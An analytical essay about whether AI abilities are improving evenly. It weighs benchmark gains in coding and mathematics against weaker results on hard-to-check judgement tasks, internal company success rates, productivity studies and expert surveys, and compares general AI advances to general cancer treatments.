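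The ARC tests are meant to cover things that people can do easily and AI can't, so fast progress on them is better evidence that AI abilities improve together than fast progress on another coding test. But once the best models have done badly on a famous test, developers have every reason to work on it, and a later jump in scores could come from that targeted work as easily as from a general improvement in ability.

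In the autumn of 2026 general-purpose models also began to settle old problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) describes its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In the same month OpenAI's and Anthropic's models separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time any program needs to solve a certain logic problem. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) notes that a proof checker, a program that verifies every step, had confirmed OpenAI's version. In December Anthropic posted a counterexample by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

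These results come from different fields, and programmers use models of the same family to write software. The results also complicate Epoch AI's earlier finding that Claude was relatively weak at advanced mathematics. Skill at coding may have spread to mathematics, or Anthropic may have started paying for mathematics training too, but outsiders can't tell which from the proofs.

A computer can check the answers to all of these problems. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding the successful attempts. The method works best when a program can instantly tell success from failure. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. In the 1970s, combination chemotherapy looked just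 as general to people who considered only the cancers it cured.

### Where abilities lag

METR's November update included some tasks that a computer cannot score. In one, models had to design a new test of AI abilities, and METR's researchers judged the results. In another, models had to rate philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the researchers considered none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models rated arguments less well than people did. It also describes Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on hard-to-score tasks. Judgement therefore lags behind coding but is also improving, though METR's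 Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Reliability is uneven even within one kind of work. METR tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the agent's time horizon. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 per cent time horizon therefore averages over tasks the AI always completes and tasks it always fails.

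Haznitrama and colleagues found a different kind of unreliability when they gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model searches a grid of boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes it has already ruled out. On the easy picture version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three identical runs, with a spread almost as large as the score, while people scored about 0.96. People mostly failed by forgetting where they had looked, but the models had the full history available and didn't use it properly. These models are now a generation or more old. Still, the result explains how one factor can account for 75 per cent of the variance in benchmark scores while models do badly at tasks people find trivial, because most benchmarks leave those tasks out.

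Companies' own records show AI doing worse on real research tasks than on METR's task set. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of the tasks its staff delegate that would take a researcher two to four hours. That implies a 50 per cent horizon of around three hours at most, roughly a ninth of the 27 hours METR measured for the best public models. The figures for OpenAI's agents come from its *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes the agents' abilities as a jagged frontier.

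The gap is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks on which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark scores predict for the same models. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam's other figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's trend suggest.

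If he is right about the slower growth, catching up could take much longer than the first column of the table above suggests. But his comparison relies on horizons he estimated from Epoch AI's index, not on METR's direct measurements. He also discusses the seemingly strong objection that some of the delegated tasks are impossible. If a fifth of them are, even the most capable agent could complete no more than 80 per cent. Success also declines very gradually, from 80 per cent at 12 minutes to 46 per cent at two to four hours. This suggests that something besides length, such as vague instructions or missing context, makes many of OpenAI's tasks hard.

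*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic doubt that no existing measure gives a true scale of ability. Going from 40 to 60 per cent on a mathematics test doesn't make someone 50 per cent better at mathematics. So whether two abilities improve "at the same rate" depends partly on the units. Comparing dates is safer, because the year AI first matched skilled people at a task doesn't depend on the scale.

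### Having an ability and using it

Some abilities seem to lag only because using them takes time. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and gave it to the first patient in a phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026), the company calls the trial the first of its kind. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Daraxonrasib took about as long from its first patient to approval. Patients still have to consent and take the drug long enough to show a difference. This wait delays AGI under an economic definition but not under one based on mental ability.

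AI ability should be easiest to turn into results in software because, unlike cancer research, it doesn't require recruiting patients. Even there, the gains shrink before they reach customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

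One explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by 30 per cent when coding made up about 36 per cent of the work:

1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3

The rest would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. This calculation is rough because more activity isn't the same as faster work, but 36 per cent is a believable share.

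Another explanation is that the extra code is not very good. METR (2025) found on 18 real tasks that agents of early 2025 often wrote code that worked but could not be used as it was, because it lacked tests or was poorly written. The evidence for this explanation has since weakened. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise.

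METR's trials of how much AI speeds up programmers show the same change. The early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down, but newer ones speed them up, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR no longer trusts the method, because some developers now refuse to do certain tasks without AI, and AI helps most on those tasks.

Faster research could bring the missing abilities sooner, but AI companies disagree about how much AI speeds up their own research. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from early November which claims that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In October, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026).

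### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers have tended to put the automation of tasks long before the automation of occupations. The 2023 survey that gave medians of 2047 and 2116 had 2,778 respondents, who also put dates on a 10 per cent chance:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2037 | 2116 |

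The 69-year gap between the medians for tasks and occupations is weak evidence that AI will master tasks one by one long before it can do whole jobs. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that outperformed people at every task would also outperform them at every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because the survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The most likely explanation is that the wording changed what people pictured. "Tasks" may bring to mind things AI can nearly do, while "occupations" may bring to mind surgeons or plumbers. The median for occupations had also been 2164 only a year earlier, which suggests that respondents had no firm view.

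These forecasts are now out of date. The researchers made them seven months after the release of GPT-4, when the best models had time horizons of minutes. In a 2025 survey, 76 per cent of AI experts thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, but the survey predates the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026.

### Cancer research has general tools too

Some advances in cancer research apply to more than one cancer. Checkpoint inhibitors, a type of immunotherapy drug, stop tumours from switching off the patient's T cells, and they work against melanoma, lung cancer, kidney cancer and several others. In 2017 the FDA approved one of them, pembrolizumab, for any solid tumour with a particular fault in repairing DNA. Gene sequencing is even more general, because it helps researchers study every cancer.

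These tools improved treatment for many cancers at once, but by very different amounts. Only about 1 per cent of pancreatic tumours have the fault that pembrolizumab's 2017 approval covers, and checkpoint inhibitors do little for the rest. Reinforcement learning seems similarly uneven, since it works best where a computer can check the answer.

A general advance spreads much faster in AI than in cancer treatment. Researchers usually need a separate trial, lasting years, for each cancer a drug might treat, and they ran dozens for pembrolizumab. An AI company that trains a better model gets all of its abilities at once, good and bad. METR needs one or two weeks, sometimes more, to measure a new model's time horizon.
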